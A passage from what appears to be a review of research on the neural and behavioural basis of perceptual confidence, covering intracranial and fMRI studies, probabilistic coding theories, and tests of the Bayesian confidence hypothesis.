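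The patients judged whether dots were moving left or right and answered by moving a mouse cursor from the bottom of the screen to a target in one of the top corners. The researchers told them to start moving only once they had decided, and counted the start of the movement as the time of the decision. The dots stayed on the screen during the movement. Patients then rated their confidence from 0 ("sure incorrect") to 100 ("sure correct"). They were right 79% of the time. They took 1.4 seconds on average to start moving and about 1.5 seconds more to click. On about 10% of trials, they changed their minds on the way and went to the other target.

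Goueytes and colleagues measured fast electrical activity, between 70 and 150 cycles per second, which reflects the combined activity of many neurons near the electrode. They focused on 102 recording channels that responded to the dots. In 41 of these, activity ramped up more steeply before faster decisions, as it should if it tracks accumulated evidence. These 41 channels were spread over all the regions the researchers examined. Activity in nine of them varied with confidence in the 0.4 seconds before the decision, and activity in 11 did so in the 0.4 seconds after it. Seven of those 11 were in the insula, a part of the cortex folded deep inside the side of the brain.

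When the researchers then pooled the channels in each region, only two regions showed both accumulation and a link to confidence. In the pre-supplementary motor area, in the upper middle part of the frontal lobe, activity varied with confidence before the decision but no longer did by the time the hand moved. In the insula, the effect came later and lasted well past the decision. These results held after controlling for decision time, and the main ones also held after controlling for mouse speed.

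A race model is consistent with these findings. The researchers set its parameters from decision times and accuracy, and let it keep accumulating evidence for up to a second after the decision before reading out confidence. For 13 of 15 patients, this explained the data better than stopping at the decision, and the readout came 0.3 seconds after the decision on average. The simulated signals looked like those in the pre-supplementary motor area when accumulation stopped at the decision, and like those in the insula when it continued to the end of the trial.

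Goueytes and colleagues acknowledge that the early signal might have nothing to do with computing confidence. A later total of accumulated evidence includes the earlier total, so trials that end with high confidence will usually have had stronger evidence before the decision too. In simple diffusion without a bound, the totals after 1 second and 1.3 seconds correlate at √(1/1.3), or about 0.88. If the insula computed confidence from the later total, sorting trials by confidence would still reveal a difference in any area that carried the earlier one.

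The contrast between the two regions is also less secure than the title suggests. No patient had enough responsive channels in both, so the researchers couldn't test the difference statistically. They found an effect after the decision in one region but not the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. The start of the movement is also an imprecise marker of the decision, because a hand takes time to start moving after the person has decided, and people may go on deciding while it moves. The link to changes of mind is even more tentative. Activity in both regions differed on those trials, but the trials were few, and the result disappeared when the researchers used only the channels that had shown signs of accumulation.

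Goueytes and colleagues couldn't tell from the recordings whether a patient had seen leftward or rightward motion, so they couldn't separate the winning accumulator from the losing one. *Distributed Neural Decision Variables in Human Cortex Shape Decision Confidence*, a 2026 conference poster from Hamburg, describes an attempt to separate them using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and is about as fast as EEG. People watched two striped patterns, one on each side, as their contrast kept changing, and judged which had the higher average contrast. In motor areas, the signals for the two options were largely in opposite hemispheres and tended to move in opposite directions. Both the winning and the losing signal helped predict confidence.

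This is closer to Vickers's balance of evidence than Zylberberg and Shadlen's finding in LIP is. They found that the winning side was more informative, but they couldn't compare both sides on the same trial.

Confidence was also higher when more areas of the cortex favoured the chosen option. The Hamburg researchers suggest that confidence comes from agreement among many local decision circuits. But if each area carried a noisy copy of the same evidence total, averaging more copies would also predict confidence better, even if the brain never compared the copies.

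### Do people and monkeys differ?

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch concluded that their monkeys formed choice and confidence in parallel. Most of these studies in people don't contradict that, because they find signs of confidence by the time of the choice. The human results mainly add a later stage, and differences between the tasks explain much of the discrepancy. Unlike the monkeys, people usually rated their confidence after choosing, often with the stimulus still in view, so they had good reason to keep accumulating evidence. When people report both at once, their results look more like the monkeys'. Grogan and colleagues note that in their group's earlier work with simultaneous reports, the CPP already varied with certainty at the moment of choice.

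LIP recordings would also be a poor way to find a later stage of evaluation because, as Murphy and colleagues point out, neurons there stop firing once the animal starts the movement that reports its decision. The supplementary eye field is one place where that stage might appear, since its neurons still distinguished high bets from low ones after the monkey had made its choice.

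## Does visual cortex carry a probability distribution or only an estimate?

LIP and the frontal areas depend on what visual cortex sends them. When a monkey looks at a faint tilted pattern, its visual neurons might send only a best estimate of the tilt, or they might send a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible tilt. A later area could use the distribution to work out the chance that "tilted right" is the correct answer. If it received only the estimate, it would need another clue to the estimate's reliability, such as the faintness of the pattern.

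Most experiments on this question use gratings, which are patches of parallel stripes. Neurons in V1, where most visual signals first reach the cortex, respond most strongly to particular orientations, much as MT neurons respond most strongly to particular directions of motion.

### Spike counts as a likelihood

In 2006, Ma and colleagues proposed that neurons encode distributions in probabilistic population codes. Their idea starts from the likelihood of a grating's orientation, which is the probability of the observed spike counts if the grating had that orientation. One set of counts gives a likelihood for every orientation, higher for some than for others.

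Suppose each neuron's average count follows a bell curve around its preferred orientation, with a width of *w* = 20°. Suppose also that the preferred orientations are evenly spaced, and that the neurons spike at random and independently of each other. The log likelihood of an orientation *s* is then

log likelihood = constant − [*r*₁(*s* − *s*₁)² + *r*₂(*s* − *s*₂)² + …] / 2*w*²,

where *r*₁ is the first neuron's spike count, *s*₁ is its preferred orientation, and so on. The likelihood is a bell curve. It peaks at the average of the preferred orientations, counting each neuron once for every spike it fired. Its standard deviation is *w*/√*N*, where *N* is the total number of spikes.

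If neurons that prefer 60°, 80°, 100° and 120° fire 2, 6, 6 and 2 spikes, and the others stay silent, the likelihood peaks at 90° and has a standard deviation of 20/√16, or 5°. If the grating is fainter and the same neurons fire 0, 2, 2 and 0 spikes, the likelihood still peaks at 90°, but the standard deviation is 10°. If all orientations are equally common, an observer should be 98% sure that the orientation is above 80° in the first case and 84% sure in the second.

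In this code, the pattern of firing across the neurons gives the estimate, and the overall level of firing, or gain, gives the uncertainty. As Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) explain in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, the theory predicts that higher uncertainty goes with lower gain. According to the theory, the noise in sensory neurons also has exactly the form that lets a later area recover the distribution with simple operations.

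The code makes it easy to combine evidence, because a later area only has to add up the spikes. Adding the 4 spikes from the faint grating to the 16 from the clearer one gives 20 spikes and a standard deviation of about 4.5°, the same result as Bayes' rule gives. In 2008, Beck and colleagues applied this idea to moving dots. If LIP neurons add up spikes from MT, their activity could represent a probability for every direction. This would fit with Yang and Shadlen's task with shapes, in which LIP activity roughly followed the log odds.

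### Variability as a set of samples

In neural sampling, the main alternative, a population's activity varies because at any moment it represents one possible state of the world, drawn at random from the distribution. It spends more time on probable states than on improbable ones. For the faint grating, successive samples might be 94°, 78°, 101° and 88°. The share of samples above 80° estimates the probability that the orientation is above 80°.

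That estimate is rough when there are few samples. If the true probability is 84%, an estimate from 10 independent samples will typically be off by about 12 percentage points, and one from 100 samples by about 4. An animal that decides quickly would therefore have noisy confidence even if its neurons sampled from exactly the right distribution. But samples are flexible. To find the average reward for an action, a later area only needs to work out the reward for each sample and average the results.

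Lippl and colleagues point out that the two theories can both be true of the same neurons, although they seem to use noise in opposite ways. When an animal is less certain, its neurons fire fewer spikes under a population code, while their activity varies more under a sampling code. But activity that samples the features of an image can also work as a population code for the orientation of a grating, so evidence for one theory need not count against the other.

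### When is a signal probabilistic?

Both theories face the problem that anyone who knows how noisy a signal about orientation is can infer a distribution from it. A thermometer accurate to about one degree provides only a number, but someone who knows its accuracy can infer a distribution of temperatures. Similarly, an experimenter who decodes a distribution from V1 might be supplying the knowledge of the noise. If allowing such an inference were enough to represent probabilities, every neuron in the brain would represent them, and there would be no point in asking whether visual cortex does.

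Lippl and colleagues distinguish two problems. A population of neurons that seems to represent uncertainty might instead represent something that causes it, such as low contrast. And even if the neurons do represent uncertainty, the brain might use that signal in a rule of thumb. Suppose a driver estimates a car's speed by averaging its apparent speed with the usual speed on that road, giving the usual speed more weight when visibility is poor. The driver can follow this rule without calculating probabilities, but there is always some set of assumptions about noise that makes it identical to Bayesian inference.

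They propose two tests. The first is source invariance, which requires a signal of uncertainty to be the same whatever caused the uncertainty. Suppose a faint grating and a bright grating with added visual noise both leave an animal uncertain about orientation, with a standard deviation of 10°. Neurons that represent uncertainty should respond to both in the same way, so it should be hard to tell from their activity which grating the animal saw. The second test requires the signal to reflect uncertainty about orientation in particular, rather than uncertainty about colour or a general feeling of being unsure.

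The second test is probabilistic transfer, which checks whether the animal can use its uncertainty correctly in a new task. Suppose that on each trial a person either judges whether a grating is tilted left or right of vertical or takes a small sure reward instead of answering. Their choices show how uncertain they are at each contrast. The experimenter then removes the sure reward, pays $2 for a correct "right" and $1 for a correct "left", and lets the person practise with bright gratings only.

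The person should now answer "right" whenever the probability of "right" is above one third. If the best estimate is 3° left and the standard deviation is 5°, that probability is 27%, so "left" is the better answer. If the standard deviation is 10°, it is 38%, and "right" is better. Someone who uses probabilities should therefore switch to "right" the first time a faint grating gives them the same estimate. Someone who has only learned to answer "left" for estimates more than about 2° to the left would have to relearn the task at the new contrast.

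This standard excludes some well-known evidence. When people combine sight with another sense, they give more weight to the more reliable one, and many researchers have taken this as a sign of probabilistic representation. Lippl and colleagues object that a system could give the same answers by finding the best-fitting value, without representing how likely the other values are.

Passing the transfer test would be strong evidence, but failing it would be harder to interpret. An animal might represent probabilities in visual cortex and still be slow to understand a new payoff, or have no way of sending those probabilities to the part of the brain that learned the new task.

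Source invariance could also be too strict if taken literally, since a brain may have good reasons to track whether it's dark or foggy as well as how unsure it is. Lippl and colleagues allow for this by treating both properties as matters of degree. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) also lists invariance as a criterion, and adds that the signal should cause behaviour. The recordings from visual cortex described below are all correlational, so they can't establish that the signal causes behaviour.

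### Uncertainty in monkey V1

In 2020, Walker and colleagues recorded from visual cortex while monkeys sorted gratings into two categories. Both categories had the same average orientation, but one was narrow and the other wide. The best answer depends on how uncertain the animal is. If the standard deviations of the categories are 3° and 15°, an observer with a perfect view should answer "narrow" when the grating is within about 5.5° of the average. If visual noise has a standard deviation of 10°, the cutoff moves out to about 13.4°, because a grating from the narrow category will often look further from the average than it is. An estimate 10° from the average should therefore lead to "wide" when the view is perfect and "narrow" when it is this noisy.

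Walker and colleagues decoded a likelihood over orientation from V1 activity on each trial, and found that it predicted the monkeys' choices better than an estimate of orientation alone. This was also true among trials with the same contrast, so the width of the likelihood didn't just reflect the grating's contrast. These results are good evidence that V1 activity contains information about uncertainty, and that this information is related to the monkeys' choices.

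This result is weaker evidence that V1 represents the uncertainty itself. As Lippl and colleagues note, the monkey's impression of the contrast can vary even when the contrast is fixed. If V1 activity happens to be low on some trial, a normal grating may look faint, and a later area may then rely less on the estimate. V1 would then represent contrast, and the uncertainty would first appear outside V1. Keeping the contrast fixed can't rule this out. Comparing several causes of uncertainty could, but the same-contrast analysis doesn't do that. The experiment also doesn't test transfer to a new task.

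*Representation of uncertainty in macaque visual cortex*, by Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues, comes closer to meeting the first criterion. They found that several sources of uncertainty affect how much the gain of individual V1 neurons varies, which Lippl and colleagues count as a demonstration of source invariance. This signal differs from the original population code, in which the level of the gain, rather than its variability, carries the uncertainty. But the study has no behavioural results, so it can't show whether monkeys use the signal, let alone whether they use it according to the rules of probability.

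### From V1 to a confidence report

Neither of these studies measured confidence. Boundy-Singer and colleagues did in 2025, recording from V1 while monkeys simultaneously reported a pattern's orientation and their confidence. They then tried to predict both reports from the neurons' activity. Nonlinear decoders predicted confidence better than linear ones, which only add up weighted spike counts, but were no better at predicting the choice.

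A difference like this could arise even if V1 provided only an estimate. A right-minus-left difference in spikes is enough to make the choice, but confidence depends on how far that difference is from zero in either direction, which adding and subtracting spikes alone can't compute.

Zylberberg and Shadlen's linear decoder could predict accuracy from LIP partly because they trained it separately on left and right choices, which avoids this problem. Computing decision reliability requires another nonlinear step, dividing by an estimate of the noise.

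The result is therefore better evidence about where the brain computes confidence than about the code it uses. An area that receives V1's output can get the choice by adding and subtracting V1 responses, but it needs a nonlinear computation to get the confidence. This makes it less likely that V1 already contains a confidence signal that later neurons can simply add up. It doesn't show whether the later area starts from a distribution or from an estimate and some measure of its quality. The advantage of nonlinear decoders also doesn't test source invariance, and predicting reports within one task can't show transfer to another.

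### Uncertainty in human visual cortex

Janneke Jehee's group has looked for the same kind of signal in people. *Pupil-Linked Arousal Modulates Precision of Stimulus Representation in Cortex* (Geurts, Ling and Jehee, 2024) describes an fMRI experiment with 32 participants. On each trial, participants saw a grating at 10% contrast for 1.5 seconds, waited six seconds, and then rotated a bar to match its orientation. They reported their confidence by sliding a dot along a scale. Each person did 440 to 520 trials, and their answers were off by 5.8° on average.

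fMRI measures activity in small cubes of brain called voxels, each of which contains a great many neurons. The researchers chose 2,000 voxels in V1 and two neighbouring areas, V2 and V3. Using all but one of a person's runs in the scanner, they estimated how each voxel responds to different orientations, how noisy it is, and how much of that noise it shares with other voxels. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every orientation from the activity on each trial of the remaining run. The wider the resulting distribution, the higher the "decoded uncertainty".

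In the group's first analysis of these scans, in 2022, people were more confident when the decoded distribution was narrower. Activity in the insula, anterior cingulate and prefrontal cortex was related to both the decoded uncertainty and the reported confidence. Goueytes and colleagues later found signals of confidence in the insula in patients. Confidence was not related to the overall level of activity in visual cortex, to blinks or to where people were looking, so people weren't just reporting low confidence when they had missed the grating.

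The decoder estimated orientation reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.60 between decoded and true orientations. Its estimates of uncertainty were much more weakly related to behaviour. When the researchers divided each person's trials into ten groups by decoded uncertainty, the correlation between that uncertainty and the variability of the person's answers was 0.13, or 0.10 after they allowed for some orientations being harder than others. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Scanner noise must explain some of this weakness, and a small correlation can still be real, but other factors may also have a large influence on people's answers.

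The decoded distribution describes what a researcher who has the scan should believe about the grating. It reflects noise in the scanner as well as in the brain, and it leaves out any differences between neurons in the same voxel. If the brain has a distribution of its own, the decoded one is at best a rough indication of its width.

The 2024 analysis suggests that the width varies partly because alertness does. People's pupils tend to widen when they are more alert. When the decoded distribution was narrower, the pupil had dilated more before the grating appeared, and it stayed larger while the grating was on the screen. People were also more confident and more accurate on trials when their pupils dilated more. Geurts and colleagues conclude that alertness makes the representation in visual cortex more precise.

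This account is plausible, but it also allows another explanation for the link with confidence. Someone who feels alert might expect to do well and report high confidence without using any information about uncertainty from visual cortex. Decoded uncertainty and confidence would still be correlated, because alertness affects both. Researchers could test this by checking whether decoded uncertainty still predicts confidence among trials with the same pupil size, although pupil size is only a rough measure of alertness.

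All the gratings in this experiment had the same contrast, so it could not test for source invariance. Dai, Cooke and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, used contrasts of 1%, 5% and 10% in a conference poster, *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity*. The decoded distributions were wider at lower contrasts, where people's answers were also less precise. The distributions still followed spontaneous changes in precision from trial to trial. The researchers conclude that the code for uncertainty is robust to different sources of noise, and that it seems to depend on gain, much as the theory of population codes predicts.

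That is progress, but a signal can respond to two sources of uncertainty without representing uncertainty the same way for both. Lower contrast weakens responses in visual cortex, so a decoder that accounts for response strength will produce a wider distribution even if the brain represents only contrast. A stricter test would match a 5% grating on an alert trial with a 10% grating on a drowsy one, so that the person is equally uncertain about both. If the activity still clearly showed which contrast the person had seen, but not how uncertain they were, it would be better to call it a representation of contrast.

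Neither human experiment tested transfer, because the participants did one task throughout. Lippl and colleagues cite some behavioural evidence for transfer from a 2008 experiment by Whiteley and Sahani, in which people compared the positions of two visual stimuli when the possible answers earned different rewards. The participants did almost as well as possible without immediate feedback, so they probably weren't learning the right answers by trial and error. But the experiment didn't record brain activity, so it can't show where the brain represented the probabilities.

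Theories of neural codes have a similar gap. According to Lippl and colleagues, nobody had investigated whether probabilistic population codes allow this kind of transfer, and nobody had shown that brains use samples in the way such transfer requires. They are more hopeful about a third proposal, distributed distributional codes, in which each neuron represents the average of some function of the stimulus. A later area could approximate the average reward in a new task as a weighted sum of these averages, without relearning the task for each level of uncertainty.

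### A whole distribution, or two numbers?

A signal could pass both of Lippl and colleagues' tests without being a full distribution. In the spike-count example, the likelihood is a bell curve, so its peak and width describe it completely. An animal that kept only those two numbers, 90° and 10°, would make the same choices and bets as one that kept a separate probability for every orientation. It would also adapt just as well to new payoffs.

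Rahnev, in *The case against full probability distributions in perceptual decision making*, argues that researchers have taken for granted that the brain represents a full probability distribution. He describes five ways the brain could represent a stimulus for a decision, which preserve different amounts of information about uncertainty. He concludes that the evidence can rule out only the simplest, a single estimate with no information about uncertainty, and that the other four all fit the data. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) discusses several such alternatives, including a few samples, summary statistics such as a mean and variance, and a truncated distribution that keeps only the most probable possibilities.

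This objection to experiments with two possible answers is persuasive, because once an observer knows that the probability of "right" is 84%, the details of the distribution don't affect the choice or the bet. Walker and colleagues compared a likelihood with a bare estimate, and the link between decoded uncertainty and confidence in people depends on the width of the distribution. Both results therefore count against a bare estimate, but not against an estimate with a width.

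But Rahnev's argument is about what the evidence has established, so it doesn't show that the brain lacks full distributions. He later debated the question with another sceptic, Ned Block, and two proponents of probabilistic perception, Jehee and Rachel Denison. Rahnev, Block and colleagues (2021) report substantial disagreement over what it means to claim that perception is probabilistic and how to test that claim. If a mean and a variance are enough to count as a probability distribution, the two sides may disagree less than they appear to.

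A better test would use a distribution that two numbers can't summarise. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution*, another fMRI study, used dots that all moved in the same direction. A moving dot leaves a faint streak, like a car's headlights in a long-exposure photograph. The streak shows the line the dot moved along but not which way it went. An observer who combines streaks with velocity signals should therefore have a distribution with two peaks, one at the true direction and a smaller one at the opposite direction.

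The distributions decoded from visual cortex had two peaks, and the peaks predicted the direction and size of people's errors. A mean and a variance describe such a distribution poorly. If the dots are probably moving right but might be moving left, a single broad curve centred on "right" makes "up" more probable than "left", even though the observer has good reason to think "left" is more probable.

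This is the best evidence that visual cortex contains information about the shape of a distribution, but it doesn't show that the brain uses the shape. Visual cortex could have separate signals for velocity and for the orientation of the streak, and each could influence people's answers without any neuron combining them into probabilities. In that case, the two-peaked distribution would first appear when the decoder combined the signals.

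Most studies of confidence ask only about the answer a person has just given, so bets on other answers could help. Suppose people see motion too briefly to be sure of its direction, and most say "right". The experimenter could then let them choose between two small bets with the same payoff, one that the true direction was left and one that it was up. People who use both peaks should choose left. People who have only a best estimate and a width should choose up, since it is closer to their estimate. The experiment would show whether people can bet on possibilities other than their own answer, but it wouldn't prove that they have the full distribution, because a few samples or a truncated distribution could also favour left.

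## Behavioural tests: do confidence reports match the probability of being right?

A person's visual cortex could encode a full probability distribution even if their confidence reports don't match it. Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015), in *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, compare a confidence report to a summary statistic: the brain has to reduce a whole distribution to one number, and may distort the information in doing so. Behavioural experiments test the reported number without measuring brain activity.

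According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, the confidence people report is the posterior probability that their choice is correct, given the evidence and an accurate understanding of the task. Meyniel and colleagues define confidence this way, while Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, treat the hypothesis as a claim that could be false. People who have never heard of the theory can give sensible answers when asked how confident they are, so they already have some meaning of the word in mind, which may differ from this definition.

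In the strict version of the hypothesis, someone who says "80%" is right 80% of the time. Most experiments test a looser version, in which any two choices that are equally likely to be right get the same confidence rating. Someone who always says "60%" when the probability is 80% fails the strict test but passes the looser one.

### Four signatures

Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence*, worked out how confidence should behave if it is the probability of being right. Choices made with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Among trials of the same difficulty, confident choices should be right more often than unsure ones. Easier stimuli should raise confidence in correct choices but lower it in errors, as in signal detection theory. When the stimulus favours neither answer, confidence should average exactly 75%, even though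 accuracy is 50%.

The 75% follows if the stimuli range evenly from strongly left to strongly right and symmetric noise shifts what the observer perceives. A stimulus that seems to be some distance to the right was rightward unless noise pushed it right by more than that distance. The observer's confidence in "right" is therefore the percentage of noise values below the perceived value. On a neutral trial the observer perceives only noise, which is equally likely to fall at any percentile. Percentiles from 50 to 100 produce "right" choices with 50 to 100% confidence, and the lower half does the same for "left", so the average is 75%.

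This figure depends on the mix of trials. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and nearly all stimuli are weak, averaging 0.5 to one side or the other, the ideal observer's confidence on the rare neutral trials averages only about 67%.

Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a Statistical Computation in the Human Sense of Confidence*, found several of these patterns in people. But the patterns don't show that someone is calculating posterior probabilities, because much simpler methods produce them too. In an ordinary left-right task, someone who rates only the distance between the sample and the criterion will produce similar curves. Hangya and colleagues got the same patterns from the p-values of a t-test, a routine statistical test for a difference between two averages, and present this as a sign of how general their results are.

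A missing signature doesn't refute the hypothesis either. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019) show in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* that an ideal observer who can tell how easy each stimulus is should be more confident in errors on easier stimuli. In the earlier signal detection example, errors lay on average 0.64 from the criterion when the motion was weak and 0.37 when it was strong. An observer who knows the strength gets the log odds by multiplying this distance by twice the average sample, and the average sample was 0.5 for weak motion and 2 for strong. At those average distances, the log odds are 0.64 for weak motion and 1.48 for strong, or 65% and 81% confidence. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's monkeys, which bet high more often on errors when the motion was strong, may therefore have been doing what a Bayesian observer would do.

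Adler and Ma conclude that nobody knows how much evidence the presence or absence of a signature provides. They compare complete models of people's responses instead.

### Noisy tilts

Their experiment used tasks in which distance from the criterion does not by itself determine the probability of being right. Eleven people saw a tilted grating or ellipse for a twentieth of a second, then pressed one of eight buttons to report both a category and one of four confidence levels. The stimuli had six levels of clarity. In one task, the two categories were centred 4° to either side of horizontal, each with a standard deviation of 5°. In the other, both were centred on horizontal, but one had a standard deviation of 3° and the other 12°, much like the categories that Walker and colleagues' monkeys learned.

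In the first task, if a stimulus seems to be tilted by *x* degrees and visual noise has a standard deviation of *σ*,

log odds = 8*x* / (25 + *σ*²).

To be 73% sure (a log odds of 1), an ideal observer needs an apparent tilt of 3.1° without noise, 6.3° when the noise *σ* is 5° and 15.6° when *σ* is 10°. Someone who ignores the noise would use the same cutoff at every noise level.

People took the noise into account. Summed over the eleven subjects, the Bayesian model fit better than the model with constant cutoffs by 2,265 points of log likelihood, where a difference of more than 5 counts as very strong evidence. But some simple rules fit even better. Their cutoffs change with the noise, or with its square, and the observer never calculates a probability. They outperformed an improved version of the Bayesian model by 1,398 and 1,167 points.

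Adler and Ma tried to improve the Bayesian model's fit by letting its observer be wrong, first about the spread of the categories and then about its own noise. Both changes helped, but the Bayesian model still fit worse than the model it was compared with, by 768 and 362 points. It also fit worse in a second experiment, where people got feedback and reported their confidence separately.

In the first task the ideal Bayesian cutoffs are a quadratic function of the noise, so a quadratic rule with adjustable constants can come very close to them. Its better fit suggests that people moved their cutoffs in the right direction but by the wrong amounts. Adler and Ma lean towards treating the simple rules as benchmarks that a better theory should match, not as a description of what people compute. Some of the mismatch with the Bayesian model may not concern confidence, because in the main experiment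 a simple rule also fitted better when the researchers modelled only the choice of category.

They also point out that most studies of neurons and confidence used stimuli that varied in only one way, such as motion strength. In such tasks, a neuron that follows the sample looks the same as one that follows the probability of being right.

### A third option

With two options, the probability of one determines the probability of the other. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* (Li and Ma, 2020) used a task with three. Subjects saw three overlapping clouds of coloured dots and one black dot, reported which cloud the black dot came from, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The display stayed on the screen throughout, so there was little visual noise.

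The researchers compared three quantities that people might report as confidence: the probability of the chosen cloud, as the Bayesian confidence hypothesis requires; the gap in probability between the two most probable clouds; and the overall uncertainty across all three clouds. If the probabilities are 60%, 39% and 1% for one dot and 55%, 23% and 22% for another, the first choice is more likely to be right, but the second has the larger gap (32 points against 21).

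The gap explained the ratings best in all three experiments, which had 13, 11 and 11 participants. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, it beat the probability of being right by 391, 541 and 100 points. The margin was smallest in the experiment with feedback, but that experiment included more easy trials on which the models make similar predictions, and simulations showed that this alone could explain the smaller margin.

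Rules that didn't use the probabilities did no better, unlike in Adler and Ma's experiment. So people may well have computed something like a probability for each cloud and then reported a different summary of those probabilities. Li and Ma suggest that confidence reflects the chance of having made the best possible choice. This is useful to know because a close runner-up might be the better option if your calculation is noisy.

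The gap would be a poor guide to betting, though. If a sure reward is worth 58% of the prize, a person should bet on the first dot and take the sure reward on the second. No cutoff on the gap can produce those decisions, because the gap is larger for the second dot. Monkeys in two-choice tasks don't face this problem, because a larger gap between two options always means a higher probability for the best one.

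### Back to left and right

People might use shortcuts only when a task is complicated, so Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, tested the simplest case, in which people judge whether a noisy grating tilts left or right.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the average sample lies 1 from the criterion on easy trials, 0.5 on medium ones and 0.25 on hard ones. A sample that falls 1 from the criterion then gives an 88% chance of being right on easy trials, 73% on medium ones and 62% on hard ones. Someone who knows the difficulty and wants to say "fairly sure" only when the chance of being right is at least 73% must set the cutoff at 0.5 from the criterion on easy trials, 1 on medium ones and 2 on hard ones.

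People barely moved their cutoffs, both when Xue and colleagues told them the difficulty before each trial and when the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials with feedback after every one. Each experiment had 20 subjects, and in each, models with cutoffs on the evidence fitted better than matching models with cutoffs on the probability of being right.

This is compatible with Adler and Ma's finding that constant cutoffs fit badly, because their cutoffs were in degrees of tilt, whereas signal detection theory measures evidence in units of noise. A cutoff that stays constant in units of noise will move in degrees when the noise changes. Boundy-Singer and colleagues' account also predicts this shift, since decision reliability is distance divided by noise. Both sets of results are consistent with people adjusting for noise without working out the odds of being right.

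In the experiment with constant difficulty, people moved towards the Bayesian pattern after only a few hundred trials. Xue and colleagues scored how much the cutoffs changed between hard and easy trials, with 0 for no change. Between the first and second halves of the experiment, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.47 when the cutoffs were measured on the evidence and fell from 0.77 to 0.52 when they were measured in log odds. A monkey that has bet juice on its choices tens of thousands of times could have moved much further, so its bets may not share all the faults of human ratings.

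### The positive evidence bias

In the best-known departure from the hypothesis, people seem to give too much weight to the evidence for their choice and too little to the evidence against it when judging their confidence. Suppose right-preferring neurons fire at 30 spikes per second and left-preferring ones at 20 on one trial, and at 60 and 50 on another. The difference is 10 both times, so if the noise is also the same, "right" is equally likely to be correct on both trials. But people tend to be more confident on the second.

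In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) tracked chance fluctuations in moving dots and flickering bars. Fluctuations towards either option affected what people chose, but their confidence depended almost entirely on fluctuations towards the option they had chosen, mostly those early in the trial.

Aitchison and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, model this idea simply. A target appears in one of two intervals, which produce signals *x*₁ and *x*₂. The observer chooses based on the sign of *x*₂ − *x*₁, but confidence is just the signal from the chosen interval. According to Xue and colleagues, the Bayesian model fitted best in one of the study's two experiments and tied with another model in the other, so the bias doesn't dominate every task.

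Adler and Ma's data also fit poorly with the extreme version. A grating from their wide category is less likely to have a 20° tilt than a 10° one, so direct evidence for "wide" gets weaker as the tilt grows. People still became more confident in "wide", as they should, because the probability of such a tilt falls much faster for the narrow category.

Peters and colleagues (2017) looked for the bias in recordings from the brain surface of patients judging whether pictures showed faces or houses. According to *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023), a classifier estimated the neural evidence for each answer on every trial. The difference between the two predicted patients' choices better than the evidence for the chosen answer alone, but it did not predict their confidence any better. Failing to find an improvement is weaker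 than showing that the brain ignores evidence for the other answer.

Odegaard and colleagues (2018) used the bias to separate confidence from accuracy in monkeys. They recorded from the superior colliculus while the monkeys judged two kinds of motion stimulus with equal accuracy but different confidence. A decoder could read the monkeys' choices from the neurons about equally well in both conditions. The activity therefore followed the monkeys' accuracy, or the confidence they ought to have had, rather than the confidence they showed.

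In Kiani and Shadlen's experiment, LIP activity predicted the monkeys' bets, but the same fluctuations in activity would also have made their choices more or less likely to be right. A stimulus that changes confidence but not accuracy would show which of the two LIP activity tracks.

### Can the bias be rational?

Webb and colleagues argue that the bias may come from a strategy that suits everyday vision but not these experiments. They trained artificial neural networks to classify handwritten digits and photographs, and to predict whether each answer would be correct. They trained other networks to judge tilted gratings, with the option of taking a smaller, certain reward instead. During training, they varied both the contrast of the images and the amount of noise.

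All the networks developed the bias without being designed to. When the researchers raised contrast and noise together so that accuracy stayed the same, the networks' confidence rose or they opted out less often.

The bias arises because a network trained on images of varying contrast learns that a strong signal usually means a correct answer. When the researchers varied only the contrast during training, the bias in the digit networks grew from 0.05 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they varied only the noise, the bias reversed, because noise was then the better guide to mistakes. Networks trained with a constant ratio of contrast to noise had no bias.

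The networks' choices and confidence relied on a common internal variable, yet a decoder that used every layer of a network reproduced Peters and colleagues' result. The apparent separation between choice and confidence vanished when the decoder used only the last layer before the output, so the separation in the human recordings may also depend on which signals were decoded. In *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*, Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021) favour a different explanation, in which neurons that inhibit each other to different degrees weigh the evidence differently for choice and confidence.

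Networks can show that a bias could come from experience, but not that the human bias does. A direct test would be to train people on images in which only the noise varies and see whether their bias shrinks or reverses. The bias might be flexible, since in an earlier experiment that Webb and colleagues cite, a related mismatch between confidence and accuracy largely disappeared once people got feedback on their confidence ratings.

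If Webb and colleagues are right, a biased confidence report could still be a probability, calculated for the conditions in which the person learned to see. Xue and colleagues warn that this kind of defence can make almost any report count as Bayesian if theorists can attribute to people whatever mistaken beliefs about the task fit the data. Webb and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they can measure and change what their networks learned from, which is much harder with people.

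### Misjudging one's own noise

Meta-uncertainty can also make confidence a poor guide to accuracy. Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2023) tested this on data from six earlier studies of perceptual and cognitive decisions, and their model described the choices and confidence ratings well. Meta-uncertainty differed between people, was stable over time, and carried over between some kinds of task but not all. Experimenters could also change it.

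Some mismatch between confidence and accuracy therefore seems to be a lasting trait of the person. Someone who uses the right rule can still show a mismatch if they estimate the noise badly. Xue and colleagues' models also fitted better when they included noise in the confidence judgement itself.

### What a bet adds, and what it distorts

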